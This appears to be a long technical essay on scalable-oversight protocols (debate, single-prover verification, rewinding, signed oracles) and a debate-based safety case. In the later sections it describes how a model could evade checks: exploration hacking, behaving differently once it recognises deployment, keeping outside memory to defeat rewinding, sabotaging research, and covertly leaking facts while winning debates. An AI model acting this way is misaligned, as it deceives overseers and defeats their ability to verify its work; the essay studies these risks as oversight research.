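The new protocol also seems to require much less work than prover-estimator debate. Suppose each claim has three subclaims that all agree under majority vote, so that q = 3 and ρ = 3/2, and the debate has depth 10. Catching a wrong answer with 99 per cent probability then takes 264 debates. Alice gives 30 answers in each, or 7,920 in all, compared with 88,573 values in the full tree. The bound on Bob's circuit for a single prover-estimator debate of this size was about 10^15 gates. Gates and answers are different units, and that bound may be far from tight, but by these counts the new protocol starts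 to require less work than the full tree at depth 6, and prover-estimator debate only at depth 119.

The protocol reduces the debaters' work but can require more human answers. Each of the 264 debates can end with a question to a person, while doubly-efficient debate needs at most one such question, after Alice has written out the whole tree.

The theorems of Li and colleagues cover Alice's work and the number of debates, but not the computation needed to find the weights. The dual has q unknowns, but it can have a constraint for each of the 2^q − 1 non-empty sets of subclaims. That is about a million constraints for 20 subclaims, which a computer can handle, but about 10^18 for 60.

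No known method is fast for every combining rule. If the weights are all 0 or 1, they satisfy the dual exactly when the answers to the subclaims with weight 1 settle the conclusion, whatever the other answers are. Such a set of subclaims is called a certificate. According to *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022), checking a proposed certificate is coNP-complete when the combining rule is given as a short description. That makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

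Writing the rule out as a full table doesn't remove the exponential growth. Aaronson's algorithm for ordinary block sensitivity, in *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties*, takes on the order of N^2.322 · log N steps for a table with N = 2^q entries. Bob's task is easier because he needs to cover only the list of answers that Alice gave, while the algorithm covers every possible list.

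None of this matters for many natural rules. In a vote where Alice calls m subclaims true and e errors would overturn the result, each of the m subclaims gets a weight of 1/e, and ρ = m/e, so finding the weights for a vote among 60 studies takes one division. Bob doesn't need the best weights either, because the proof works for any weights that satisfy the constraints and total at most ρ.

### Why no black-box protocol can do much better

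Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d is close to optimal if human judgment is a black box. For the proof, they combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit, but it can query the oracle at most m times.

Suppose every claim in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. Then for every such checker, some other set of human answers reverses the truth of the top claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. This change is the advantage of a distinguisher that is limited in how much it reads instead of how long it runs, as in the example of the three-bit strings. Bob can follow the protocol without using indistinguishability, but the proof that he can't do much better relies on it.

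The majority vote with six true subclaims illustrates this. Suppose we divide the six into three pairs and the checker can ask one question. There must be a pair that it asks about with probability at most 1/3. If both subclaims in that pair were false, the conclusion would be false too, but the checker would see a difference only if it asked about that pair.

In a deeper tree, the same step applies again inside each of the two subclaims. At depth 3, changing eight of the 729 bottom answers can reverse the top claim, and a single question hits one of the eight with probability at most 1/27. A checker needs at least 0.98 · ρ^d questions to be right 99 per cent of the time under both sets of answers. That is 27 questions here, compared with the protocol's 123. If all nine subclaims must be true at every level, the checker must ask about at least 715 of the 729 answers.

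The sensitivities multiply from level to level because the measure is fractional. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, found that ordinary block sensitivity can grow faster. Their example is a six-input function with block sensitivity 4. When they fed copies of it into one another over many levels, the growth rate approached 4.5 per level. This corrected earlier work that had assumed a rate of 4.

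Letting the checker talk to Alice for longer doesn't help. Raz, Tardos and colleagues (1998) showed in *Arthur-Merlin games in Boolean decision trees* that when only questions to the input count, a single message from a prover is as useful as any number of rounds. Aaronson explains that extra messages are useless when communication is free because, once the prover has stated the whole input, the verifier can work out anything else the prover might say.

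The lower bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, because it counts Bob's oracle queries as well as the judge's, and in that protocol Bob predicts the human answers for the whole tree.

Two assumptions about the oracle leave some room for improvement. The first is that all the questions at the bottom are different. If they were all the same, one answer would settle everything. The second is that every pattern of human answers is possible, whereas real judgments are often related. If nine papers use the same faulty dataset, a person who discovers the fault in one learns something about the other eight, but a checker that treats human judgment as a black box can't assume any such connection. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols may have to relax the black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as classical interactive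 proofs would require.

### Could a protocol exploit Alice's limits?

The proof of the lower bound also allows Alice unlimited computation. She follows the same strategy under both sets of human answers, so under the altered set she lies by behaving as she would if the original answers were true, however much computation that takes. A protocol that works only against provers with limited computation might therefore need fewer than ρ^d questions.

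Li and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help, perhaps by letting him exploit what she can't compute. Prover-estimator debate already assumes that Alice has limited computing power, but it still needs stable arguments and on the order of ρ^d debates, so the assumption hasn't yet extended debate to more fragile arguments.

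Beth Barnes's idea is a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. It would have to distinguish an honest proof with 1,000 necessary steps, all of which Alice can verify, from an obfuscated argument of the same length that has steps she can't verify.

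## Verification with a single prover: statistical against computational soundness

An honest Bob in the October 2026 protocol only has to pick subclaims at random with the right probabilities. A judge could leave that to a small program, and the protocol would then need only one AI model. In July, Chen and colleagues had taken a different approach to single-prover verification, describing a task as an oracle circuit and asking how a prover can convince a verifier of the circuit's output without an opponent. They give some protocols with statistical soundness and others with computational soundness for the same task, so one can compare what the two guarantees require.

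### Robust computations

Most of these protocols require a robust computation. An oracle circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a program queries an expert on whether each of 60 studies supports a drug, and outputs "yes" if more than half do. If 40 studies support it, at least ten answers must change to change the output, so on this input the program is robust for ε = 9/60, or 15 per cent.

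When later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer may change the program's next question. An answer counts towards ε only if it is wrong for the question actually asked, so the oracle's true answer to the new question does not count.

If the verifier has time to run the circuit, three steps are enough to use robustness:

1. The prover sends a list of all the oracle's answers.
2. The verifier runs the circuit with those answers and checks that it gives the claimed output.
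3. The verifier picks t positions at random, puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so all t samples miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. In the drug example, a liar has to falsify at least ten of the 60 answers, and 26 samples will include at least one of the false answers more than 99 per cent of the time. With six million studies in the same proportions, 26 samples would still be enough.

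This protocol is statistically sound and already saves most of the human work, but the verifier has to read every answer and run the whole circuit. More elaborate protocols mainly reduce the verifier's own computation.

The soundness proof here uses robustness. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover whose argument is unstable goes unrewarded, but a false answer still earns nothing on average, so soundness there does not depend on stability. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a prover can reverse the verdict by changing one answer, and a verifier who samples 26 answers will miss the change 74 per cent of the time. In the October debate protocol, Bob measures how fragile Alice's answers are before he proceeds. Chen and colleagues include no such check, so someone has to establish beforehand that robustness holds on every input, as their definition requires.

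Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This protects against honest mistakes, but it doesn't make lying harder. If five people answer each question, a liar has to falsify only three answers to change the result. In a chain of 1,000 judgments that must all be right, three false answers out of 5,000 can therefore reverse the conclusion. The verifier would have to check about 3,900 answers to catch this with 99 per cent probability, whereas asking each original question once would take only 1,000. Chen and colleagues leave a formal account of redundancy as an open problem.

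Robustness and stability sometimes lead to the same number of human answers. In the ten-level tree where every claim is a majority of three subclaims that all agree, a prover has to falsify 1,024 of the 59,049 answers at the bottom to reverse the top claim. The verifier needs 264 samples to catch this with 99 per cent probability, and the October protocol needs the same number of debates. But Alice gives 7,920 answers in those debates, whereas a single prover has to work out all 59,049.

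### The price of statistical soundness

The comparison below of Chen and colleagues' main results omits constants, logarithmic factors, and the lengths of questions and hashes. The input has length n, and the circuit contains ℓ oracle questions and has depth D, the length of its longest chain of operations. The questions fall into d levels, and those at each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. The designers choose σ to set the error.

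| | Statistical, one level of questions | Statistical, d levels | Computational, any number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's time | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | 1/ε + n |
| Questions to the oracle | σ/ε | σd/ε | 1/ε |
| Rounds | D | dD | Constant |
| Chance that a false claim passes | 2^−σ | 2^−σ | 1/2 in each run |
| Cheating prover | Unlimited | Unlimited | Polynomial time |

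To compare them fairly, we can repeat the computational protocol seven times and set σ = 7, so that a false claim passes less than 1 per cent of the time in every column. Take a circuit with a million oracle questions, depth 100, an input of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1:

| | Statistical, one level | Statistical, ten levels | Computational, seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's time | 7 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^3 |
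| Questions to the oracle | 70 | 700 | 70 |
| Rounds | 100 | 1,000 | A constant times seven |

These figures illustrate growth and do not predict running times. With one level, computational soundness cuts the verifier's time by a factor of 10,000 but doesn't reduce the number of human answers. With ten levels, it also cuts the number of human answers by a factor of ten.

The term εℓD accounts for most of the verifier's time in the statistical columns, and it grows with the circuit. A circuit that tolerates 10 per cent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01 per cent, so the designers can lower ε from 0.1 to 0.0001. The verifier's time then drops almost 500-fold, but the number of questions rises from 70 to 70,000, which makes the lower ε a poor choice if human answers are the scarce resource. By these rough counts, a verifier who kept ε at 0.1 would do better with the simple three-step protocol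 if the circuit had fewer than about 70 million gates.

### What a hash does that a checksum cannot

If the prover knows which answers the verifier will sample before it has to fix the full list, it can make only those answers correct. The list must therefore be fixed before the verifier reveals its choices. In the three-step protocol, the prover fixes the list by sending it, but then the verifier has to read the whole list.

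A hash tree fixes the list with one short string. The prover applies a hash function to each question and its answer, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. To reveal one entry out of a million, the prover sends that entry together with about 20 hashes from neighbouring branches, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. The full protocol has four steps:

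1. The verifier picks a random key for the hash function.
2. The prover runs the circuit, records every question and answer, and sends the root.
3. The prover uses an argument that Joe Kilian devised in 1992 to convince the verifier that it has a list that matches the root and leads the circuit to the claimed output. The verifier reads only a small part of this argument.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and puts the same questions to the oracle.

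When ε = 0.1, the verifier checks 20 entries. A false list passes with probability about 12 per cent, well below the published error bound of 1/2.

A 256-bit root can't uniquely determine a list of a million entries, because there are far more lists than roots. Many false lists share the honest list's root, and a prover with unlimited computation could find one. The hash function must therefore be collision-resistant, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same hash. A prover that could reveal two different values for the same entry would have found such a pair.

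The statistical protocol for several levels of questions must prevent confusion between lists that a prover with unlimited computing power could construct. It uses checksums from error-correcting codes. Two different lists never have the same checksum if each differs from the list the verifier is checking in at most a fraction ε of its entries, so the checksum's length grows with εℓ. The verifier then works backwards through the levels, asking at each level for proof that the questions follow from the earlier answers. This repetition adds the factor d.

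With a single level, the questions depend only on the input, and the protocol needs no checksums. But the verifier still needs to test a long list while reading very little of it, and the best known statistical method uses messages whose length grows with εℓD.

Chen and colleagues also have a computational protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which needs only one oracle question and no robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random number u and checks that the oracle's reply to G(u) is F(u). If the answers are false, the reply equals F(u) for only a few values of u. With a combined degree of a billion and 2^128 possible values, a false F passes this check with probability about 3 × 10^−30. A database can be converted to a low-degree polynomial, but a person's judgment can't,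 because nobody can judge a contract clause at an arbitrary number. The same difficulty ruled out the IP = PSPACE proof for human judgment.

### Resetting the prover

The soundness proof for the hash tree uses a thought experiment in which someone runs the prover until it sends the root, then repeatedly returns it to that moment and asks different questions until its answers reveal the whole list. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier actually does this. A verifier who controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state and restore it later.

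The prover computes a long proof string and keeps it, and the verifier then saves the prover's state. Before each question, the verifier restores this state, then asks for the symbol at one position in the string. The restored prover has no record of the other questions, so its answer can depend only on the saved state and the position requested. The saved state therefore determines one answer for each position, as if the prover had written the string down in advance.

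A prover cannot escape this, however much computation it has. An older method achieves a similar effect with two provers who cannot communicate, but it divides the chance of rejecting a false claim by the number of symbols the verifier reads, whereas rewinding does not reduce that chance.

The theorem covers a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates that is ε-robust on the input in question. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Guan and colleagues do not require robustness on every input. After the verifier has read the circuit once and stored a summary of it:

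- An honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating prover with unlimited computation succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times brings this below 2^−40.
- The verifier's time grows like n + m + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and it asks on the order of 1/ε oracle questions.
- The prover's time is proportional to n + m + S, plus a term of about 1/ε.
- The number of rounds grows like the logarithm of n + m + S.

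The verifier is therefore nearly as fast as in the hash-based protocol, although the soundness is statistical.

The guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can fully reset. If a model can write to a file, a database or another program that keeps its contents through a reset, it can record one question and use that record when it answers the next, and the proof no longer applies. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. The protocol therefore relies on an assumption about the machine, which engineers can at least inspect, instead of one about mathematics. This assumption may be hard to meet for a model that needs tools or long-term memory.

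Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the judge from the 2018 debate experiment, retrained to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Each circuit ran this classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of them favoured a given digit. The circuits contained between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle questions. With an error of at most 2^−40, the verifier asked a median of 74 to 80 questions at every circuit size. This number hardly changed because the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32.

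At the largest circuit size, the verifier took 0.12 times as long as running the circuit directly, and the prover took about 59 times as long. Direct evaluation was unusually fast in this test because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. With a slow oracle, the verifier would be faster than direct evaluation even on much smaller circuits.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that its resource use grows as expected, but it provides little evidence about real oversight tasks. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose smallest circuits were robust for ε of at least 1/8. They point out that a verifier could estimate such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a circuit processes the answers further, or when earlier answers determine later questions.

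Their other experiment compared provers on an ordinary calculation without an oracle, the BLAKE3 hash function. They took the proof system Flock and replaced its hash-based commitments with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, and cut its time on the largest instance from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock is designed for 128 bits of security because a cheating prover can retry on its own computer until it finds a proof that passes. A prover that the verifier is watching gets only one attempt, so 40 bits are enough. The timings count saving and restoring the prover's state as taking no time, which would not hold for a large model that the verifier resets before every question.

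These protocols also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a single prover facing a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking. They find that longer reviews catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose a person answers each of 76 sampled questions correctly with probability 0.99, and the verifier rejects after any mismatch. An honest prover then passes only about 47 per cent of the time. Since a lie requires false answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions, the verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need more samples.

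### Where limiting the cheater does not help

Without robustness, a computational guarantee isn't enough to make checking short. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for computations that query a random oracle, a function whose answers are independent random bits. An argument is succinct if checking it takes much less work than running the computation, and no succinct argument covers all computations that query such an oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier may interact and soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computation.

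*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the same hard computation, which we can picture as a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. The claim is that some row contains only zeros. Anyone who knows that row's m-bit label can confirm the claim with m questions. Finding the row without help is hopeless for large m, since each row is all zeros with probability 2^−m.

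Suppose a cheating prover picks a row at random and runs the honest prover's program, but answers the program's questions about that row with zeros. Its messages are the same as an honest prover's would be if the row were all zeros. The verifier can tell the difference only by asking the real oracle about that row, which requires the row's label. Even writing down such a question takes m steps, as many as there are questions in the whole check.

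A cheating prover does hardly more work than an honest one, so limiting its computation doesn't stop it. Robustness would stop it, but this computation isn't robust, because a single 1 disqualifies a row and so the claim can depend on one answer.

Chiesa and colleagues also ask whether a prover can convince the verifier without revealing the confidential data behind a claim. For example, an employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the supporting medical records. A zero-knowledge protocol would reveal nothing except that the claim is true. In the table example, the confidential data is the row's label, which an honest prover has to reveal.

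The theorem rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the data but must not be able to recover valid data in full. For large inputs, the probabilities that an honest prover fails, that a cheater succeeds and that the verifier learns a valid label must add up to more than 0.36, roughly the probability that a random table has no row of zeros. This holds even if the verifier has as much time as the full computation needs.

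Debate makes succinct checking possible here, but it doesn't restore privacy. If both debaters have the confidential data, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge. If only the prover has it, we can treat the opponent and the judge as a single verifier, and the theorem applies again.

Chiesa and colleagues propose a remedy in which the oracle signs its answers. Anyone with the oracle's public key can then check that an answer is genuine without querying the oracle again. The prover keeps its record of signed answers private and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a record with valid signatures that leads to the claimed output. Assuming collision-resistant hash functions, this works for every oracle-aided computation, and the verifier never has to query the oracle. The method does not require robustness or an honest opponent.

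Signatures protect confidential data and save the verifier's time, but somebody has to sign every answer. Trusted hardware can do this for a database, and a laboratory can sign its measurements, but people have to sign their own judgments. In doubly-efficient debate, a model saves human effort by predicting what people would say, but it can't predict their signatures. If an assessment depends on 59,049 human judgments, people have to make and sign all of them, so signatures don't reduce the amount of human work.

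### Which guarantees depend on unproved hardness

A guarantee can limit the cheating side's computation without assuming that any problem is hard. Prover-estimator debate does this, because Bob's probabilities only have to match what one fixed class of provers can detect. The protocols covered so far sort as follows:

| Protocol | Cheating prover's computation | Unproved hardness assumption | What else soundness needs |
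|---|---|---|---|
| Debate from 2018 | Unlimited | None | An honest opponent with unlimited computation |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited | None | An honest opponent who can predict human answers |
| October 2026 protocol | Unlimited | None | Random choices that the prover can't foresee |
| Single prover, statistical | Unlimited | None | A robust computation |
| Rewindable prover | Unlimited | None | A robust computation and no outside memory |
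| Prover-estimator debate | A fixed class of strategies | None | An estimator that matches this prover |
| Single prover with a hash tree | Polynomial time | Collision-resistant hashing | A robust computation |
| Single prover with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | A lattice problem called SIS | An oracle that answers at arbitrary numbers |
| Signed oracle | Polynomial time | Collision-resistant hashing | An honest signer who keeps the key secret |

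Only the guarantees in the last three rows would fail if the relevant problem turned out to be easy. Discoveries in late 2026 have made that possibility less remote.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It implied that no algorithm could solve every case with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. The paper reports that such an algorithm exists, that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

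This doesn't contradict the assumption behind the hash tree. The theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm finds collisions, and a bound like 2^(n/log n) is consistent with the refutation and still grows faster than every polynomial. Collision-resistant hash functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproven.

The refutation also does not immediately threaten the hash functions in use. To search for a collision with a 3-SAT algorithm, we would write the hash function as a circuit and give each gate its own variable. So n would be the number of gates, which is tens of thousands or more, rather than the 256 bits of the output. A generic search finds a collision in a 256-bit hash in about 2^128 steps, so a 3-SAT algorithm would need to take fewer than 2^128 steps at that value of n to do better.

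The refutation rules out some stronger forms of security. If a hash function's circuit size is proportional to its output length λ, finding collisions can't require 2^(cλ) steps for any fixed c > 0. Designers who relied on such a margin now need larger functions. Guan and colleagues also cite a preprint from 28 October that uses the refutation to compute elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in subexponential time. That affects proof systems built on elliptic curves, but the protocols of Chen and colleagues use hash functions and lattices.

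The refutation also weakens Dwork and colleagues' negative result about tests with oracle access to a predictor, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the main reasons to believe the kind of conjecture they assumed.

Anthropic and OpenAI's December joint statement on cryptographic weaknesses is harder to assess because they named no algorithms and restricted access to their findings. Outsiders can't tell whether any hash function or lattice problem is affected. If one hash function fails, designers can replace it, because the theorem holds for any collision-resistant family. Earlier verdicts would also remain sound unless the prover already had the attack, because a cheating prover has to find a collision for a fresh key before each run ends.

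That exception matters more for AI oversight than for most uses of cryptography. The companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and a model capable of such help is the kind that would play the prover. Computational soundness then assumes that the prover lacks an ability that its examiners may not be able to measure. Guan and colleagues doubt that this trade is prudent for scalable oversight, and their doubt seems justified when the hash tree mainly saves machine time.

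## Using the guarantee in a safety case for a trained model

The theorem about prover-estimator debate describes players who reply to each other almost as well as they can, but a company that wants to deploy a trained model needs a safety case for that particular model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model trained through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol.

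The safety case is for an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on a job that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger the safety case examines is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment.

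### Where the proof enters

The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well answers correctly, apart from a small share of errors.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. The job can tolerate that many errors.

The theorem supports only part of this:

| Step in the argument | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose | Type of support |
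|---|---|---|
| Efficient strategies exist that are close to equilibrium | A proof | Theorem |
| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable | Evidence about training |
| It has settled near the right equilibrium | Evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more, which nobody yet knows how to get | Evidence about training |
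| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full tree of arguments | A proof | Theorem |
| The full tree gives true answers, even with small changes | Trial debates with people; nothing yet for stability | Experiment and theory |
| The error rate doesn't drift | Debate about every action, with regular retraining | Deployment procedure |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Threat modelling, isolation and resets | Analysis of the job |

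The protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote in May 2025, and its first version contained the mistake about conditional probabilities. The corrected proof from July 2026 is the natural candidate for the two theorem rows. It shows that a circuit for a suitable Bob exists, but not that training can find it.

The "full tree" row is there because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare them with the answers from a process too large to run, which would explore every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every end point. The theorem assumes the human answers at those end points are correct, so it can't show that this process finds the truth.

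It could fail if Alice uses the same word differently in different branches. For example, she might claim that every module of a program has been "tested", meaning a full test suite for some modules and a single trial run for others. Each subclaim is true in its own sense, and a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to object. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

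*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case after development to justify deployment, whereas safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because its argument includes the training method, the isolated datacentre and the continued retraining. But the sketch analyses only one of its three threats in detail and barely discusses the other two, malicious code and escape from the datacentre.

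### What one error in a thousand allows

Suppose every step holds and the model makes an error once in 1,000 uses on average. Over a million uses, the company should expect about 1,000 errors. If each costs $10 to fix, the total is $10,000, or one cent per use. An average-case guarantee is enough for a job like this because it doesn't matter which uses go wrong.

If any single error could be catastrophic, the same guarantee is useless. Even if errors were independent, the chance of a million uses without an error would be about 1 in 10^434. For a 99 per cent chance of no errors in a million uses, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

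The equilibrium theorem can in principle give either rate, but only under very demanding conditions. With a stability of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, an error rate below one in 1,000 requires that Alice be unable to answer the subclaims on at most one question in 1.28 million, and that her argument be unstable on at most the same fraction. An error rate below one in 100 million lowers both limits to one question in 128 billion and increases the bound on Bob's circuit by a factor of 10^10.

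Most jobs lie between these extremes. Suppose 100 of the million uses could end in catastrophe. If errors are spread evenly, the expected number of catastrophic errors is 0.1. But the model could also be wrong on all 100, because that is only a tenth of the 1,000 errors the average allows. The October 2026 protocol covers each question separately, but it guarantees an honest strategy only for questions with sufficiently stable arguments.

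Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error and restrict the model to a low-stakes setting, where it takes many bad actions to do serious damage. Let H be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retrainings and T the total number of decisions. (They write ρ for H, but it has nothing to do with stability.) If ε is the error rate that training achieves, their bound on the total loss, leaving out constants, is

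H · (k√T + εT).

The first term covers errors the model makes while adapting to new situations, and the second covers errors that remain after training. With retraining every ten decisions and ε = 0.001, the terms in the brackets are 10,000 and 1,000 after a million decisions. The second overtakes the first after 100 million decisions, because more practice doesn't remove the remaining errors. If H is $10, the bound after a million decisions is about $110,000, but if H is the loss of the company, the bound is too large to be useful.

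The last step of the safety case is to show that the agent can't make enough bad moves in one run to sabotage a paper. This seems to require knowing how errors are spread across runs, as well as the error rate. Buhl and colleagues call the step straightforward because they calculate from the error rate alone. Suppose a run has 5,000 moves and sabotage takes 20 bad ones. An error rate of one in 1,000 gives an average of five bad moves per run. If errors were independent, about one run in three million would reach 20. But an agent that makes 20 bad moves in every fourth run and none in the others has the same error rate. It can sabotage the paper in a quarter of its runs, and retraining helps only if debate catches the bad moves.

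As a final check, the company has a separately trained checker debate the finished paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a one in ten chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, its chance of passing three would be one in 1,000. But a paper that exploits a consistent blind spot in the judges could pass all three.

Such a low error rate is also hard to measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded, but they have to estimate that payoff from actual debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a change of one in 1,000 in her accuracy moves her guaranteed payoff by only 1/256,000. In the factoring example, the last round alone gives her payoff a standard deviation of about 0.12, so reducing the standard error to 1/256,000 would take about a billion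 debates. Each debate ends with a human judgment, so in practice a simulated judge would have to supply most of those judgments.

### What training has to deliver

The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice is rewarded applies only if she knows the answers to her subclaims. A model may know things that it can't break down into subclaims it can answer. For example, an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to run next comes from many examples, and Buhl and colleagues expect that such "research taste" may be hard to defend step by step. As with unstable arguments, this limitation reduces usefulness but not safety.

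Bob also has to stay close to his best response. For an error rate below one in 1,000 in the three-level example, his payoff must be within a millionth of a point of the best he could get, although the payoff from a single debate can vary by nearly a whole point. As weak evidence that training can find an equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that computers can solve leader-and-follower games efficiently when all the strategies fit in a table, but a neural network has too many possible weights to list in one.

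The model could also hold back on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. The same system plays both sides in the sketch, so a model protecting a false answer might never try the best reply when playing Bob, and training would then appear to have converged.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her payoff falls substantially, Bob was not near his best response. If it doesn't fall, that is some reassurance, though Bob may still be avoiding a reply that would lower it. Buhl and colleagues suggest several other ideas, including using interpretability tools to predict whether more exploration would help, but they call the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

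The guarantee also covers only the distribution of questions used in training. New projects bring new questions, and a model might recognise that it is no longer in training and behave differently. The sketch addresses both problems by continuing to train the model throughout deployment. This works only if the company can tolerate the errors the model makes before the next update, which is another reason the argument fails for high-stakes uses.

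Finally, people's answers mustn't be wrong in a consistent direction. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but training reinforces systematic ones. The simulated judge may also misrepresent what people would say, perhaps deliberately. Buhl and colleagues limit the job to AI research questions without value judgments, where they expect less bias. But in the comments on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving named a bias in this area. Many organisations want AI to do safety research under this kind of oversight, and he thinks people are too ready to believe that a new safety scheme will succeed.

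### Attempts to train it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make three recommendations for experiments. First, the debaters should have different jobs, with Alice proposing and defending a solution while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. Second, Bob should state his uncertainty as numbers, which developers could get by sampling a language model several times or by reading the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Third, Bob should get several training updates for each one Alice gets, so that she always learns from debates against a nearly optimal opponent. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm.

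In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to debate. They started both debaters, Alice and Bob, from the same one-billion-parameter language model and used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round, for up to 100 rounds.

The debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The debaters either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may never find a game's equilibrium, even when that equilibrium rewards honesty, and that small scale is not the only reason for the failure.

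The first conclusion is right and doesn't contradict the theorem. The second is harder to accept because the model was so small. Before training, Bob sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so it is doubtful that Alice could answer her own subclaims, which the theorem requires. Bob was also trained to match the judge's verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas in the theorem's game he only tries to keep Alice's payoff low. He could give a separate probability for each subclaim, but separate probabilities can't express that exactly one of several claims is false. The experiment shows that following the general recipe isn't enough, but it hardly tests what happens when the theorem's conditions hold.

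Evidence about simpler forms of debate is mixed. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, but not when everyone had much the same information. The safety case is closer to the second setting, because the model's advantage is ability rather than access to a hidden text.

In the comments on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes argued for well-trained human judges and a demanding standard, such as very reliably getting the right answer, rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline. A safety case needs the demanding standard because an improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent could be a real scientific result but would still leave 200 errors in every 1,000 uses.

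Jacob Pfau, a coauthor of the safety case, expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to problems that are harder to check, even without debate. He thinks debate's practical value depends on the resources needed to make this transfer more reliable.

### Correct answers with another purpose

A model that never gave a wrong answer could still choose which true statements to make based on an objective other than its task. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues showed that a debater in doubly-efficient debate can win honestly while revealing a hidden fact through small shifts in its probabilities. They separate the task objective, here winning the debate, from a latent objective, such as passing on information that the judge doesn't need. Whenever many strategies win, a debater can pick the one that best serves the latent objective. Doubling the shift roughly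 quadruples the amount disclosed, until the transcript has revealed the fact.

Prover-estimator debate similarly leaves an honest Alice some freedom to choose among arguments. Against a truthful Bob, her average reward is exactly 1/ρ^(d+1) for any stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. The reward gives her no reason to prefer one such argument to another, so she can choose based on what else each one reveals or suggests.

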